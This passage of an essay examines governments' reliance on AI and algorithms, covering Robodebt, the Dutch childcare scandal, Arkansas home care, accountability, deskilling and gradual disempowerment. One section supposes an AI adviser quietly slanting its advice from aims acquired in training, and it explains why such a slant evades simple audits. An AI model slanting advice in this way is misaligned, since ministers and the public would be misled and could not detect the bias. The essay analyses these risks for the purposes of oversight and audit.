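If many governments consult the same few models, they may share the same blind spots, whereas a minister's unusual adviser affects only one country. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, all nine models leaned the same way on 8 of the 24 issues. The clearest exceptions concern China. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, consistently supported the Chinese government's position, while most of the others opposed it, and Röttger and colleagues found a similar difference with Alibaba's Qwen. A government that switches suppliers to avoid one country's assumptions may therefore acquire another's, and it would still depend on a supplier.

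Suppose three governments want to know whether a rent cap would reduce house building, and each has an adviser who is wrong 20% of the time. If the advisers err independently, all three governments get the wrong answer in 0.8% of cases (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If the adviser is one model that gives them all the same answer, they are all wrong in 20% of cases. They may also mistake their agreement for confirmation. Marsh makes the same point about officials within one government, whose similar prompts can produce what looks like a consensus. If all three countries adopt the cap, none can learn from a neighbour that did not.

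Governments copied one another's policies long before chatbots existed, often on the advice of the same consultants and international bodies. Models' answers also vary with wording and language, which works against uniformity. A conservative ministry writing in German may get a different answer from a progressive one writing in English. That would preserve some variety, but partly because each government would hear what it already believed. The studies here compare models' answers and do not show whether governments that use models adopt more similar policies. A ministry still has reason to be careful about getting a second opinion from another chatbot, because two models trained on much the same text may agree for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

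## Who answers for a computed recommendation that turns out wrong?

In the best-documented failures, inquiries could identify who had made the harmful decisions, but this took years, and few of those people faced serious consequences. Australia's Robodebt scheme, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and a change to home care in Arkansas all concerned payments or services to individuals. They also involved policy choices, because somebody had to approve each system before officials used it.

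The political scientist Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor. The actor must explain and justify her conduct, the forum can question her and pass judgement, and she may face consequences. Accountability can therefore fail if it lacks an actor, a forum, an explanation or consequences.

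Suppose a caseworker follows a score of 82, investigates an honest tenant and stops her rent money. If nobody can tell whether the caseworker, a manager or the software supplier made the decision, there is no identifiable actor. If the tenant can complain only to the office that made the mistake, the forum is weak. If the office replies only that the system flagged her, it hasn't given her an explanation of why. And if a tribunal agrees with her but the office treats the next tenant the same way, the ruling has had little consequence.

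### How Robodebt created false debts

Robodebt ran from 2015 to 2019 and used no machine learning. Its central calculation was simple division. A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* said it was "not technically an AI system".

A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in July 2023, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints its overview. Australian benefits depend on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office had only employers' totals for longer periods, often a whole year. The Department of Human Services compared these totals with the earnings people had declared. If the two figures differed and the person did not explain why, the system divided the employer's total evenly across the fortnights and treated the result as the person's income for each one.

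A woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then lose her job and receive benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the year. She correctly declares that she earned nothing while on benefits. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight over all 26 fortnights.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
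| What averaging assumed | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |

Suppose the benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 (an invented rule). Someone earning A$1,000 a fortnight would be entitled to 550 − 0.5 × 850 = A$125. Although the woman owes nothing, the system calculates that she was overpaid A$425 in each of 13 fortnights and issues a debt of A$5,525. The scheme could also add a 10% penalty, bringing the total to A$6,077.50.

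Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earned the same amount every fortnight of the period. It would also have worked for this woman if her employer had reported the exact dates of her job, but employers only had to give the financial year. The social policy scholar Peter Whiteford, who warned about the problem in 2017, told ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* that he had thought at the time, "they can't possibly have done that".

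Before Robodebt, officials used averaging only in limited circumstances, and often with the person's agreement that the figure was right. They treated a mismatch as a reason to look at the file, and reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. Under Robodebt, the department planned to pursue 866,857 mismatches from three years, and recipients had to disprove the debts themselves. Some had to find payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had received debts based on averaging, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. Their debt notices did not explain the calculation.

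### Why the warnings did not stop it

In late 2014, before Robodebt began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015, officials told the responsible ministers in a briefing that the law would need to change. Scott Morrison, then minister for social services, agreed that officials should develop the proposal. Within two weeks, they prepared a version for Cabinet that did not mention averaging and stated that no new law was needed. The government expected the wider package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt.

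Several bodies then had a chance to stop the scheme. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, asked in 2017 whether averaging was legal. Officials gave him a new legal opinion that cited no supporting law or court decision. When he pressed them, they also gave him the 2014 advice, with a false account of how the scheme had changed since then. He left the legal question out of his report, and for the next two years ministers cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

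In individual cases, some members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department corrected the debts in those cases but went on averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other recipients could not use them. In 2018 a law firm drafted advice that averaging was not permissible, but the department never asked for a final version.

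When a recipient challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated it as zero, hoping to avoid a ruling. It conceded a second case after the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, told it that averages could not prove a debt without further evidence. In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts from averages alone.

Those involved could be identified, and there were bodies that could hold them to account. Accountability failed because officials gave the Ombudsman misleading explanations and the department could keep losing appeals without changing its method.

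### Who paid for Robodebt

The Australian Public Service Commission's *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024) reports that 12 of the 16 current and former officials under investigation had breached the public service's code of conduct a total of 97 times. Four who still worked for the government received sanctions ranging from reprimands and fines to demotions. The law allowed no sanctions against people who had left, although some of their breaches might otherwise have led to dismissal. Those who had left included two former heads of the Department of Human Services, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon, who had breached the code 25 times between them, according to PS News.

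The Royal Commission had also referred five officials and Morrison to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which at first declined to investigate. Curtis's *National Anti-Corruption Commission drops investigation into six robodebt bureaucrats* reports that the NACC declined because the Royal Commission had already fully explored their conduct and because the NACC could not impose sanctions. Pearls and Irritations' *Ministerial responsibilities and Robodebt* says the NACC reversed its decision only after findings by its own inspector and a former High Court judge.

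In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that two of the officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* names them as Mark Withnell, who intentionally misled another department during the preparation of the Cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson, who intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The Commission did not refer either of them to prosecutors, because a criminal court could not admit key statements from its investigation and the remaining evidence was too weak. An inquiry can therefore obtain a fuller explanation than a criminal court could, but still be unable to get anyone punished.

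In *Minister Shorten Question Time transcript*, Shorten quotes the Royal Commission's finding that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled because he never asked why the legal position had reversed. Morrison, prime minister from 2018 to 2022, rejected the findings against him as "wrong, unsubstantiated and contradicted by clear documentary evidence", ThePrint reports. The anti-corruption body made no finding of corruption against him, according to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*.

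Taxpayers, who had not made the robodebt decisions, paid for the compensation, which far exceeded what the scheme had saved. The government refunded A$746 million to some 381,000 people, an average of about A$1,960 each, and also cancelled debts. Victims received about A$112 million more from a class action in 2022. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Split equally among the roughly 125,000 claimants SBS counts, that would be A$3,800 each. Felicity de Somerville, who lost A$11,500 from her bank account without warning, called the lack of criminal charges "grossly disappointing" in Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026).

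### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved a model that learned from data, but much of the harm came from the law and from officials. The tax authority, which also pays childcare benefits, used the model to score applications for risk, and staff checked those with the highest scores. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the model had used whether an applicant was a Dutch national as an indicator, and that this was unlawful and discriminatory.

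The computed recommendation did not set the penalty. Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs, and if a parent could not prove she had paid her full share, officials often demanded the whole year's benefit back. In a hypothetical case, a parent who had received €12,000 and could not account for €300 of her own share would have to repay all €12,000. Officials believed the law required this, and the country's highest administrative court agreed until October 2019. Officials also refused normal payment plans to parents they accused of intent or gross negligence.

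Some families came under suspicion without any risk score. In 2014 officials who suspected a childcare agency of fraud stopped the benefits of about 300 parents who used it, before establishing whether the parents had done anything wrong. The National Ombudsman criticised this in 2017. That year Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised that the authority had treated the parents wrongly and should compensate them, but her managers did not follow the advice.

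*Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), a parliamentary committee's 2020 report, blamed the tax authority and ministers, and criticised parliament for passing the law and the courts for upholding it. A model with no bias would have distributed the checks more fairly, but a parent who made a small error could still have lost a whole year's benefit. Parents could appeal to the courts, but for years the courts upheld the rule that was ruining them.

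The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021, although Prime Minister Mark Rutte went on to lead the next one. That month, prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. The government promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim.

### Home care in Arkansas

In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm to set the hours of home care for disabled and elderly people on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Nurses had previously used their own judgement. Under the new system they filled in a questionnaire, and the algorithm assigned each person to a category with a fixed number of hours. *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, a 2018 article in The Verge, describes Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy whose care fell from 56 hours a week to 32.

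Legal aid lawyers sued, and the litigation revealed that the software mishandled cerebral palsy and some diabetes problems. In 2018 a state judge ordered the department to stop using the algorithm because it had not given the public proper notice of the change. A federal appeals court later allowed some recipients to seek damages from officials. The courts worked as a forum here, but people who had lost hours needed a lawsuit to find out why.

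### Is there a responsibility gap?

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. People normally hold someone responsible only if she could foresee and control what happened. An engineer who writes a fixed program can predict what it will do, so she can answer for it. But if a machine changes its behaviour as it learns, its maker and operator may both be unable to predict that behaviour. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody can fairly be blamed for some of their actions.

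Lawyers foresaw Robodebt's error before the first letter went out, so it was not a case of a machine that nobody could predict. The Arkansas algorithm was a fixed formula with mistakes in it. The Dutch model did learn from data, but letting it use nationality and demanding the repayments were human decisions. None of these cases shows that Matthias was wrong about unpredictable machines, because no such machine caused the main harm.

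A critic can also argue that unpredictability may not remove responsibility, because an official who deploys a system she cannot predict knows she is taking a risk and can answer for that. This argument works well if she was careless. But suppose an agency tests a model properly, monitors it closely, and still wrongly stops payments to forty families because of an error no test would have caught. Perhaps nobody deserves blame, and to that extent Matthias is right. A tribunal could still demand an explanation and order the agency to repay the families. Under Bovens's definition, the agency can be answerable even if nobody was at fault.

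### Blaming the nearest person, or nobody

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can end up taking the blame for a failure they had little control over. The operator then protects the system in the way a car's crumple zone protects the driver, by absorbing the impact. A caseworker with three minutes for each file would be in this position if her agency blamed her for approving a wrong recommendation.

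The Australian Public Service Commission repeatedly saw very senior leaders blame their colleagues, superiors and junior staff. It did not accept this, and held that leaders who delegate a task remain accountable for it. It also did not accept being too busy as an excuse, though it acknowledged that one senior official had received about 4,000 emails a month.

Robodebt also suggests that Elish's idea can extend to the person a decision is about. The department had removed most of its staff from the process, so the nearest human was usually the person who received the debt. The 10% penalty made sense only if she had failed to report her income properly, and the department presumed this without checking. Dutch parents likewise faced unproven accusations of fraud.

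*The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), by Dan Davies, describes a different result, the "accountability sink", in which an organisation hands a decision to a rule or process so that the person it harms can't reach anyone with the power to change it. Complaints then no longer reach the people who could learn from them. Robodebt's daily operation fits this description closely. Officials deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters, and staff had instructions to send callers back to the website.

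Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, deny that AI must create such sinks. They argue that where these exist, people have designed them into the technology and the institution. The missing telephone number supports their argument, since the department could have printed it without changing the software. Their argument leaves open why a department might prefer the sink, which Davies's idea helps explain. Every caller would have taken up staff time, and the savings depended on avoiding that.

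### Cover for political choices

A computed answer can also help politicians avoid defending a choice that is theirs. How hard to pursue old overpayments, and how much hardship to accept in doing so, is a political question. Australian ministers presented Robodebt as a way to recover taxpayers' money from people not entitled to it, and maintained that the method had not changed. If they had asked parliament to let the government calculate past benefits from averages, they would have had to defend the method in public and might have lost.

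Bill Browne makes the charge about newer systems in The Point's *AI has been a flimsy excuse for government laziness, underfunding and secrecy*. When a company proposed a luxury hotel in Tasmania, the state's treasury questioned its claims about new jobs. Other officials replied that they found the numbers "reasonable" after using Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot. Browne doubts that Copilot was equipped to assess them. The officials may have had other reasons for their view, but if a minister cites the chatbot, critics have no calculation to examine.

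Even a simple system can protect officials from blame in this way. Anyone who knew the averaging rule could have found the flaw by hand, and Browne thinks that even an early version of ChatGPT would have spotted it. The rule was obscure because the department did not explain it. A language model would give officials another excuse, since they could truthfully say that nobody fully understands how it reached its answer. The Kentucky judges who set money bail less often after the legislature recommended release may also have valued protection from blame, but theirs came from a law that anyone could read.

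These cases largely support the reply that responsibility was traceable but institutions were unwilling to enforce it. Investigators named the people who misled the Ombudsman and the other department, and dated the documents the minister had signed. Australian law let officials escape sanctions by retiring, and the anti-corruption body had to be pushed into investigating. "Unwilling" is a little unfair to prosecutors, though, because they need evidence that a court will admit.

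Tracing responsibility was also slow and laborious. The Royal Commission heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 documents, and the corruption findings came eleven years after the Cabinet proposal. Very few wrong recommendations will receive that much attention. A claimant who loses A$400 because of a faulty score needs to find out within weeks, and without a team of barristers, who is responsible.

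### Private suppliers and AI agents

When a government buys a system, the agency that knows the claimant may not understand the software, and the supplier that does understand it owes the claimant no explanation. In Arkansas, part of the error came from how a contractor had set up the algorithm. Schmitz and Bryson describe a market moving from single-purpose models towards general ones that a few global companies train centrally. An agency that rents such a model may be unable to answer a tribunal's questions about it, even if its officials are honest.

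Contracts can hold suppliers responsible for errors, but any remedy usually goes to the client. Browne notes that Deloitte offered an Australian government client a refund of A$98,000 after a report it had used AI to produce turned out to be full of errors. A benefit claimant harmed by similar work would have no contract to enforce. An agency can also use a supplier to avoid learning about problems. The Australian government hired the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers to help fix Robodebt, then never took delivery of the firm's critical report.

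Agentic AI makes it harder to identify who acted because it carries out many steps between human decisions. Suppose an agent checks a tenant's rent claim, matches her with a car owned by someone else with the same name, writes to her old address and recommends stopping her payments when she does not reply. The caseworker sees the unanswered letter and approves the recommendation, but never sees the car match that caused the error. The caseworker's manager approved the agent months earlier, and the supplier may have changed the model since. Matthias's argument is stronger here than in the three scandals because the agent might have handled the same file differently on another day.

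The AI system itself can't answer for a wrong recommendation. Schmitz and Bryson argue that a bureaucracy controls its members because people care about penalties, such as losing a promotion or going to jail. An AI system has no such penalties to fear, so punishing it would not make an agency behave better. Albania's Constitutional Court likewise held that whoever holds a legal power remains responsible when using AI to exercise it.

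This still leaves the question of which human should answer for a wrong recommendation. Schmitz and Bryson describe an old bargain in which civil servants follow the rules and in return take little personal blame for the results. A caseworker who approves the agent's recommendation, as her manual requires, has kept her side of that bargain. It seems fairer to hold her responsible for what she could check in the time she had, and to hold the managers who chose the agent and set its powers and her workload responsible for the rest.

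### Could computed decisions leave better records?

Human decisions often leave poor records. The Australian Public Service Commission found that officials had not consistently made or kept notes of key conversations about Robodebt, so it could not confirm some of their claims. A computer can store the data it used, the version of the model and the result for every case. Investigators can then run a case again with one fact changed, such as the claimant's nationality, and compare the results. They can't run this test on a caseworker, who may not remember the file and will know that someone is testing her.

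But a system keeps such records only if someone designs it to. Schmitz and Bryson warn that officials who believe AI is bound to be opaque may even buy systems unsuitable for government. A language model needs especially careful records because its answer can vary between runs, and if the supplier withdraws the version an official used, nobody can repeat the test.

The legal scholar Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes that American agencies keep a dossier on each AI system behind an official action, covering the system's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. He would also treat some updates as changes to the rule itself, which would require a new public process. If a model flags rent claims in March that it would have passed in February, tenants face a stricter policy that no minister has announced. Federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025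 inventory, 445 of them high-impact.

Caputo also hopes courts and legislatures could use AI to examine the government. Regulators who recently revised one American air quality standard had to process 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page introduction to the rule. A language model could help a judge find the assumptions such a document depends on, at much lower cost than a team of experts. The proposal is untested, and a court that used the same model as the agency might miss the same mistakes. AI help would still be an improvement for people who can't examine the record at all now.

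Caputo distinguishes understanding the reasons for a decision from knowing who was responsible for it, and computer records are much better suited to the first. A complete log of Robodebt's calculations would have shown how the department arrived at every false debt, but not why the warning about the law disappeared before the proposal reached Cabinet. Investigators needed testimony, emails and briefings to find that out. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments be required, within three months, either to obtain the final version of draft legal advice or to record their decision to leave it in draft and the reasons for it. Under such a rule, somebody in 2018 would have had to write down why the department did not want the law firm's final advice.

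## Could reliance on AI become hard to reverse?

Governments have abandoned computer systems after scandals, court rulings and poor results, so reliance on them can be reversed. Reversing it becomes much harder once an agency has lost the people and skills it would need to work without the system. An agency can reach that point without anyone deciding that a computer should have authority.

Suppose the benefits agency introduces its risk score only as advice. Caseworkers must write a memo whenever they depart from it, so they seldom do. Managers see that staff nearly always agree with the score, and stop replacing those who retire. After ten years, few people remember how to assess a claim without it, the supplier understands the process better than the agency does, and other countries have bought similar systems. The agency's records, which now consist mostly of cases the score selected,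 show it working well. Each change may have seemed reasonable at the time. The evidence that agencies go through these steps is uneven.

### When only disagreement needs a reason

Suppose 10 of the score's 100 recommendations are wrong, and a caseworker who checked every file would find all 10. If an override requires a twenty-minute memo and agreement requires nothing, she may override only two. The recorded agreement rate is then 98%. A manager who mistakes agreement for accuracy will conclude that the score is nearly perfect and that the reviews waste time.

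In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), Nicolas Spatola argues that productivity targets and scarce time can make this kind of reliance rational for an employee, because she loses more than she gains by questioning the system. But the agency's rules create that imbalance, and the agency can change them. Kentucky's judges needed only a few words to override a recommendation, and they often did.

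### Help in the form of answers

The form of the advice may also affect how much people rely on it later. In *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration*, Spatola (2024) compared chatbots that gave instructions, answers or both. Describing his research in the 2026 article, he reports that direct answers were associated with greater reliance over time, and that people who had come to rely on the system were worse at noticing even obvious errors. He also found that human experts still influence people more than algorithms do.

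People who have used AI help may do worse without it than people who never had it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave American adults fraction problems. They let about half, chosen at random, consult a chatbot that had the correct solutions, then removed it without warning. In the better controlled of their two experiments with fractions, which analysed 585 people, those who had used the chatbot solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for those who had worked alone. The gap was larger in the first experiment, 57% against 74%, but that experiment may have kept more weak solvers in the chatbot group.

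| Main use of the chatbot | Share of the last problems solved |
|---|---|
| To get answers | 65% |
| To get hints or explanations | 76% |
| Had a chatbot but did not use it | 89% |
| Had no chatbot | 77% |

People chose how to use the chatbot, so the differences in the table may partly reflect differences between the people themselves, although the groups had scored about equally on a test beforehand. The session took about 15 minutes and nobody's pay depended on the answers, so the study is weak evidence about a caseworker who uses a system for years. Still, a caseworker whose screen shows only "investigate" is being given an answer, and listing three discrepancies in the file instead would be closer to giving her a hint.

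### Fewer staff

Suppose an agency's 50 caseworkers process 10,000 claims a month, or 200 each, and the agency cuts them to 10 because an AI system can handle the workload. If it later switches the system off, each of the 10 will have 1,000 claims a month. A manager who learns that the system makes twice as many mistakes as people did would still have to keep it running while she hired and trained 40 replacements.

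There is little direct evidence that reliance on AI becomes hard to reverse. Robodebt removed most staff from its process, but the Australian government could still stop raising debts from averaged income because doing so didn't interrupt anyone's payments. A system that approves payments would be much harder to switch off, since people could be left without rent money. Efficiency drives also don't always increase reliance on AI. The US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) promised in 2025 to modernise federal technology and eliminate waste, but Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* argues that it may have set back agencies' use of AI.

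### Fading skills

The best-known measurement of lost skill comes from medicine. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors who performed colonoscopies at four Polish centres. The centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, but the doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies in the three months before the AI arrived and in 22.4% in the three months after.

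The study was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the season could also explain the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, said in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that there were several reasons not to conclude that AI alone had caused the fall.

A Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors before, during and after they used a similar tool. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they had the tool and 27.2% after they gave it up. However, the margin of error includes a fall to roughly 23%, so the trial can't rule out a loss almost as large as the Polish one. The experienced doctors also found no more polyps with the tool than without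 it, so they may hardly have relied on it. In that case, using it would have had little effect on their skill.

Neither study shows what would happen to caseworkers, who interview people and interpret rules. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, argue that language models could do more damage than earlier tools. It matters little if people become slower at mental arithmetic, because calculators are reliable and arithmetic is a narrow skill. Language models are less reliable, and they can take over reading, writing and reasoning together, the skills a person needs to notice the models' mistakes. This is a good argument, but nobody has yet measured such a broad loss of skill among officials.

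### Suppliers and rivals

An agency that keeps its skilled staff may still depend on a company for the system they use. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* reports that the British government has signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic while also building its own tools. One of these, Consult, sorts public responses to government consultations using OpenAI's GPT-4o. A government can therefore own a tool without knowing how the model inside it works.

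Privacy International is a campaign group, and its examples show that Britain uses outside models, not that it couldn't replace them. Competition between suppliers and models that a government can download and run itself both make switching easier. But a government can switch suppliers without relying less on AI. When Britain wound down Redbox, many departments could already use Microsoft's Copilot instead. An agency that switches also has to repeat its tests, because what its staff learned about one model's mistakes may not apply to the next.

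Fear of falling behind other countries could discourage a government from slowing down. Privacy International thinks that an AI race is making governments less willing to regulate, and cites the European Union's plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI investment. The United Arab Emirates could also become a model that others feel they must match. But this rivalry is fairly weak in welfare administration, since a country that assesses claims for help with rent by hand loses no market or territory to its neighbour. An article on Lawfare predicts that governments will diverge according to their beliefs about AI. It contrasts the Emirates, which appointed the world's first AI minister, with Britain, which set up an institute to test AI for harms.

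### Decisions that shape the evidence

A system can also appear better than it is because its decisions determine what the agency finds out. Suppose 600 of 10,000 claims are wrong. The system flags 500 claims, and investigators find that 300 of them are wrong. Nobody checks the other 9,500, so the agency doesn't discover the remaining 300 wrong claims.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Share of wrong claims caught |
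|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims in the agency's records | 300 | 0 | 100% |
| Wrong claims in reality | 300 | 300 | 50% |

If engineers train the next version on these records and treat the unopened claims as correct, they will teach it that the 300 wrong claims the current version missed were sound. The problem is older than AI, since Amsterdam's model learned from cases that caseworkers had picked on suspicion. The agency could detect it fairly cheaply by investigating 200 unflagged claims at random. It would find about six wrong ones and could estimate how many it was missing. But this check requires people who can assess a claim without the model's score, and the agency may have let them go.

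Predictions about policy can distort the evidence more directly, by changing what happens. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, recalls the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a sound bank that fails because its customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money. Similarly, if an AI adviser forecasts that a town will decline, a ministry might cancel the town's new railway line. If the town does decline, the forecast will look accurate, and nobody can observe what would have happened with the railway. Human forecasters can cause the same problem, but a ministry is more likely to notice it if several forecasters disagree.

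### A Finnish project that kept going

An organisation can find an AI project hard to stop even before anyone depends on it. Choroszewicz and Rannisto (2026), in *Shaky Technology, Steady Momentum*, followed a project in Finnish public administration for nearly a year and a half. Its team was developing a language-model tool to help claims specialists navigate scattered, constantly changing guidance on welfare benefits. The tool never became accurate, precise or consistent enough to do what the team had promised, but the project continued.

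Researchers identified nine justifications that kept the project going, according to AlphaGalileo's *Generative AI projects persist in public administration*. Five were about the tool, including its promised savings and its benefits for employees' well-being and for fairness to citizens. The other four presented speed, boldness and experimentation as good in themselves. The most persuasive combination was that the tool would make work faster, spare staff mental effort and treat citizens more equally, so a critic of the project could seem to oppose all three.

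When the tool performed badly, the team increasingly looked for the cause elsewhere, such as in how staff worded their questions, how guidance documents were formatted or how ready the organisation was for AI. Some of these explanations may have been right, since a search tool does work badly on badly organised documents. But together they let the team treat almost any failure as a reason to train staff or reorganise the work. The team also expected outside improvements in language models to solve the problem, a hope that "proved wrong several times".

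A team that expects models to improve can reasonably continue a project after several bad results. In Finland, though, there was no result that everyone would have accepted as a reason to stop, partly because nobody could say exactly why the tool failed. The fieldwork covered only one project in one organisation, but it shows that disappointing results may not be enough to end a project when the people judging them are also promoting it. It does not show that claims specialists came to rely on the tool.

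### Systems that governments gave up

Other governments did stop. Courts put an end to Arkansas's home-care algorithm and the law behind SyRI, and Amsterdam dropped Smart Check after a disappointing trial. Virginia's judges seem to have used their risk scores less over time without any scandal. These cases are strong evidence that a government can go back after it starts to rely on a computer.

These cases also suggest what made going back possible. Amsterdam still had the caseworkers Smart Check was supposed to improve on, so it could return to them the next day. In Arkansas, people could compare their hours of care with the hours nurses had assigned them before. SyRI's opponents could challenge a specific law in court. Even so, Robodebt's income averaging lasted four years.

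The known reversals are also a biased sample, because a system whose failures go unnoticed causes no scandal. Nearly all of them concern decisions about individuals. If a cabinet follows poor AI advice on tax for ten years, the whole country may become slightly poorer, but no taxpayer can show a court what she lost. Ministers could stop using the AI adviser more easily than a benefits agency could switch off its payments, but they would have less evidence that they should.

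### Do states serve people because they need them?

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues, extends the worry from single agencies to whole societies. It argues that people could lose control of their institutions without any AI system seizing power. The argument has five premises:

1. States and markets serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and cooperate.
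2. AI will become a cheaper or better alternative to people in almost all of these roles.
3. Competition will push organisations to replace people, even if many would prefer to keep them.
4. Institutions that need people less will respond less to their votes, strikes and spending.
5. Losses in one area will cause losses in others. For example, people with less economic power will find it harder to defend their political power.

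If all five hold, each replacement could be sensible for the organisation that makes it, even though together they leave people with little influence and no way to regain it. A tax office that replaces its clerks with AI saves money and may treat taxpayers better. But a government that had replaced its clerks, soldiers and police, and that taxed AI companies instead of wages, would have much less to fear from a general strike.

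The first premise is only partly true. States that depended heavily on people's labour have also enslaved them, so being needed gives people power only if they can refuse. Governments also spend a great deal on pensioners, few of whom work or fight, because pensioners vote and because workers expect to grow old. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that votes count only as long as officials, judges and soldiers act on the result. If so, replacing people in those jobs matters far more than replacing them in factories. A country that kept people in those jobs could then automate much of its economy with little risk of this kind.

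### Slow adoption and resistance

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute how quickly such changes will happen. Narayanan's slides for the essay distinguish the invention of a method from the products companies build with it and the spread of those products through society. A model can improve greatly in a year while a ministry is still rewriting its procurement rules. According to *Lab vs. Life*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect large economic and social effects to take decades. A passage quoted in *AI is Not Normal Technology* emphasises the role of institutions in shaping those effects.

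Evidence from American government supports them only in part. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) finds that adoption has sped up but remains concentrated in a few large agencies. Gallup finds that public employees' use of AI has risen rapidly in two years but still lags behind use in leading private industries.

Slow adoption gives a government more time, but it doesn't by itself prevent dependence. Institutions may adapt to AI by reorganising themselves around it, as the Finnish team wanted its organisation to do. An agency that adapts gradually over fifteen years could end up more dependent on AI than one that hastily buys a system that fails in its first year.

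A second objection is that people will respond as the problem becomes visible. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a gradual risk will be much easier to understand once it starts to appear, and that people could use powerful AI to help them deal with it. If nearly everyone were losing power, they would have a strong reason to act. Climate change is a discouraging precedent, because governments have understood it for decades and still done too little. But they have done something, and it is hard to say in advance how closely disempowerment would resemble climate change.

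The most direct criticism comes from Jedlička, who argues that the scenario includes feedback that makes the risk worse but leaves out feedback that would slow it down, so society slides towards disaster "without meaningful opposition". Workers do strike, voters change governments and courts intervene, sometimes because they have read predictions like this one. The abandoned welfare systems support his argument, but he doesn't estimate how likely resistance is to succeed. Timing matters most, because strikes and votes can stop the process only while institutions still respond to them.

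### Who controls the adviser?

People who wanted to resist might ask AI systems which reforms would protect them, but that would help only if the systems answered honestly. Whoever controls a trusted adviser gains power through it. This could be the supplier, an intruder who altered the model, or a head of government who wrote instructions that other ministers never see. The system might also have acquired aims in training that differ from its users' aims, which could slant its advice without anyone intending it. Courtiers and lobbyists have long influenced rulers, but a single AI system could influence every ministry at once.

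A small slant in an AI's advice would be hard to detect. Suppose an AI makes 200 recommendations a year on questions so close that an honest adviser would favour industry about half the time. If a slant led it to favour industry in 110 of them, about ten decisions a year would go differently. But an honest adviser would reach 110 or more by chance in about one year in eleven, so an auditor could not prove the slant by counting a year's recommendations.

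The auditor would do better to ask the adviser the same question several times, changing only which side benefits, much as Loi changed the names of political groups. This works only if she has access to the version that ministers use and it behaves the same way for her as for them.

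## Would a more accurate system have the right to decide?

Testing cannot show whether deciding better gives anyone the right to decide for other people. That would be true even if auditors had tested an AI adviser for years, found no slant, and shown that it decided better than the officials it advised. No system has such a record on policy, and the evidence from bail courts is mixed.

Philosophers have long argued about whether the people who know best have the right to rule. They call such rule "epistocracy", and most of the arguments for and against it also apply to computers.

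### The case for obeying whoever decides better

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave one of the most influential defences of deference. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks how it can be right for one person to subject her will to another's. His answer, the "service conception", is that authorities exist to serve the people who obey them. An authority has a rightful claim to a person's obedience if it meets two main conditions:

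- She acts better on the reasons that already apply to her by following its directives than by following her own judgement.
- On this matter, it is more important that she acts well on those reasons than that she decides for herself.

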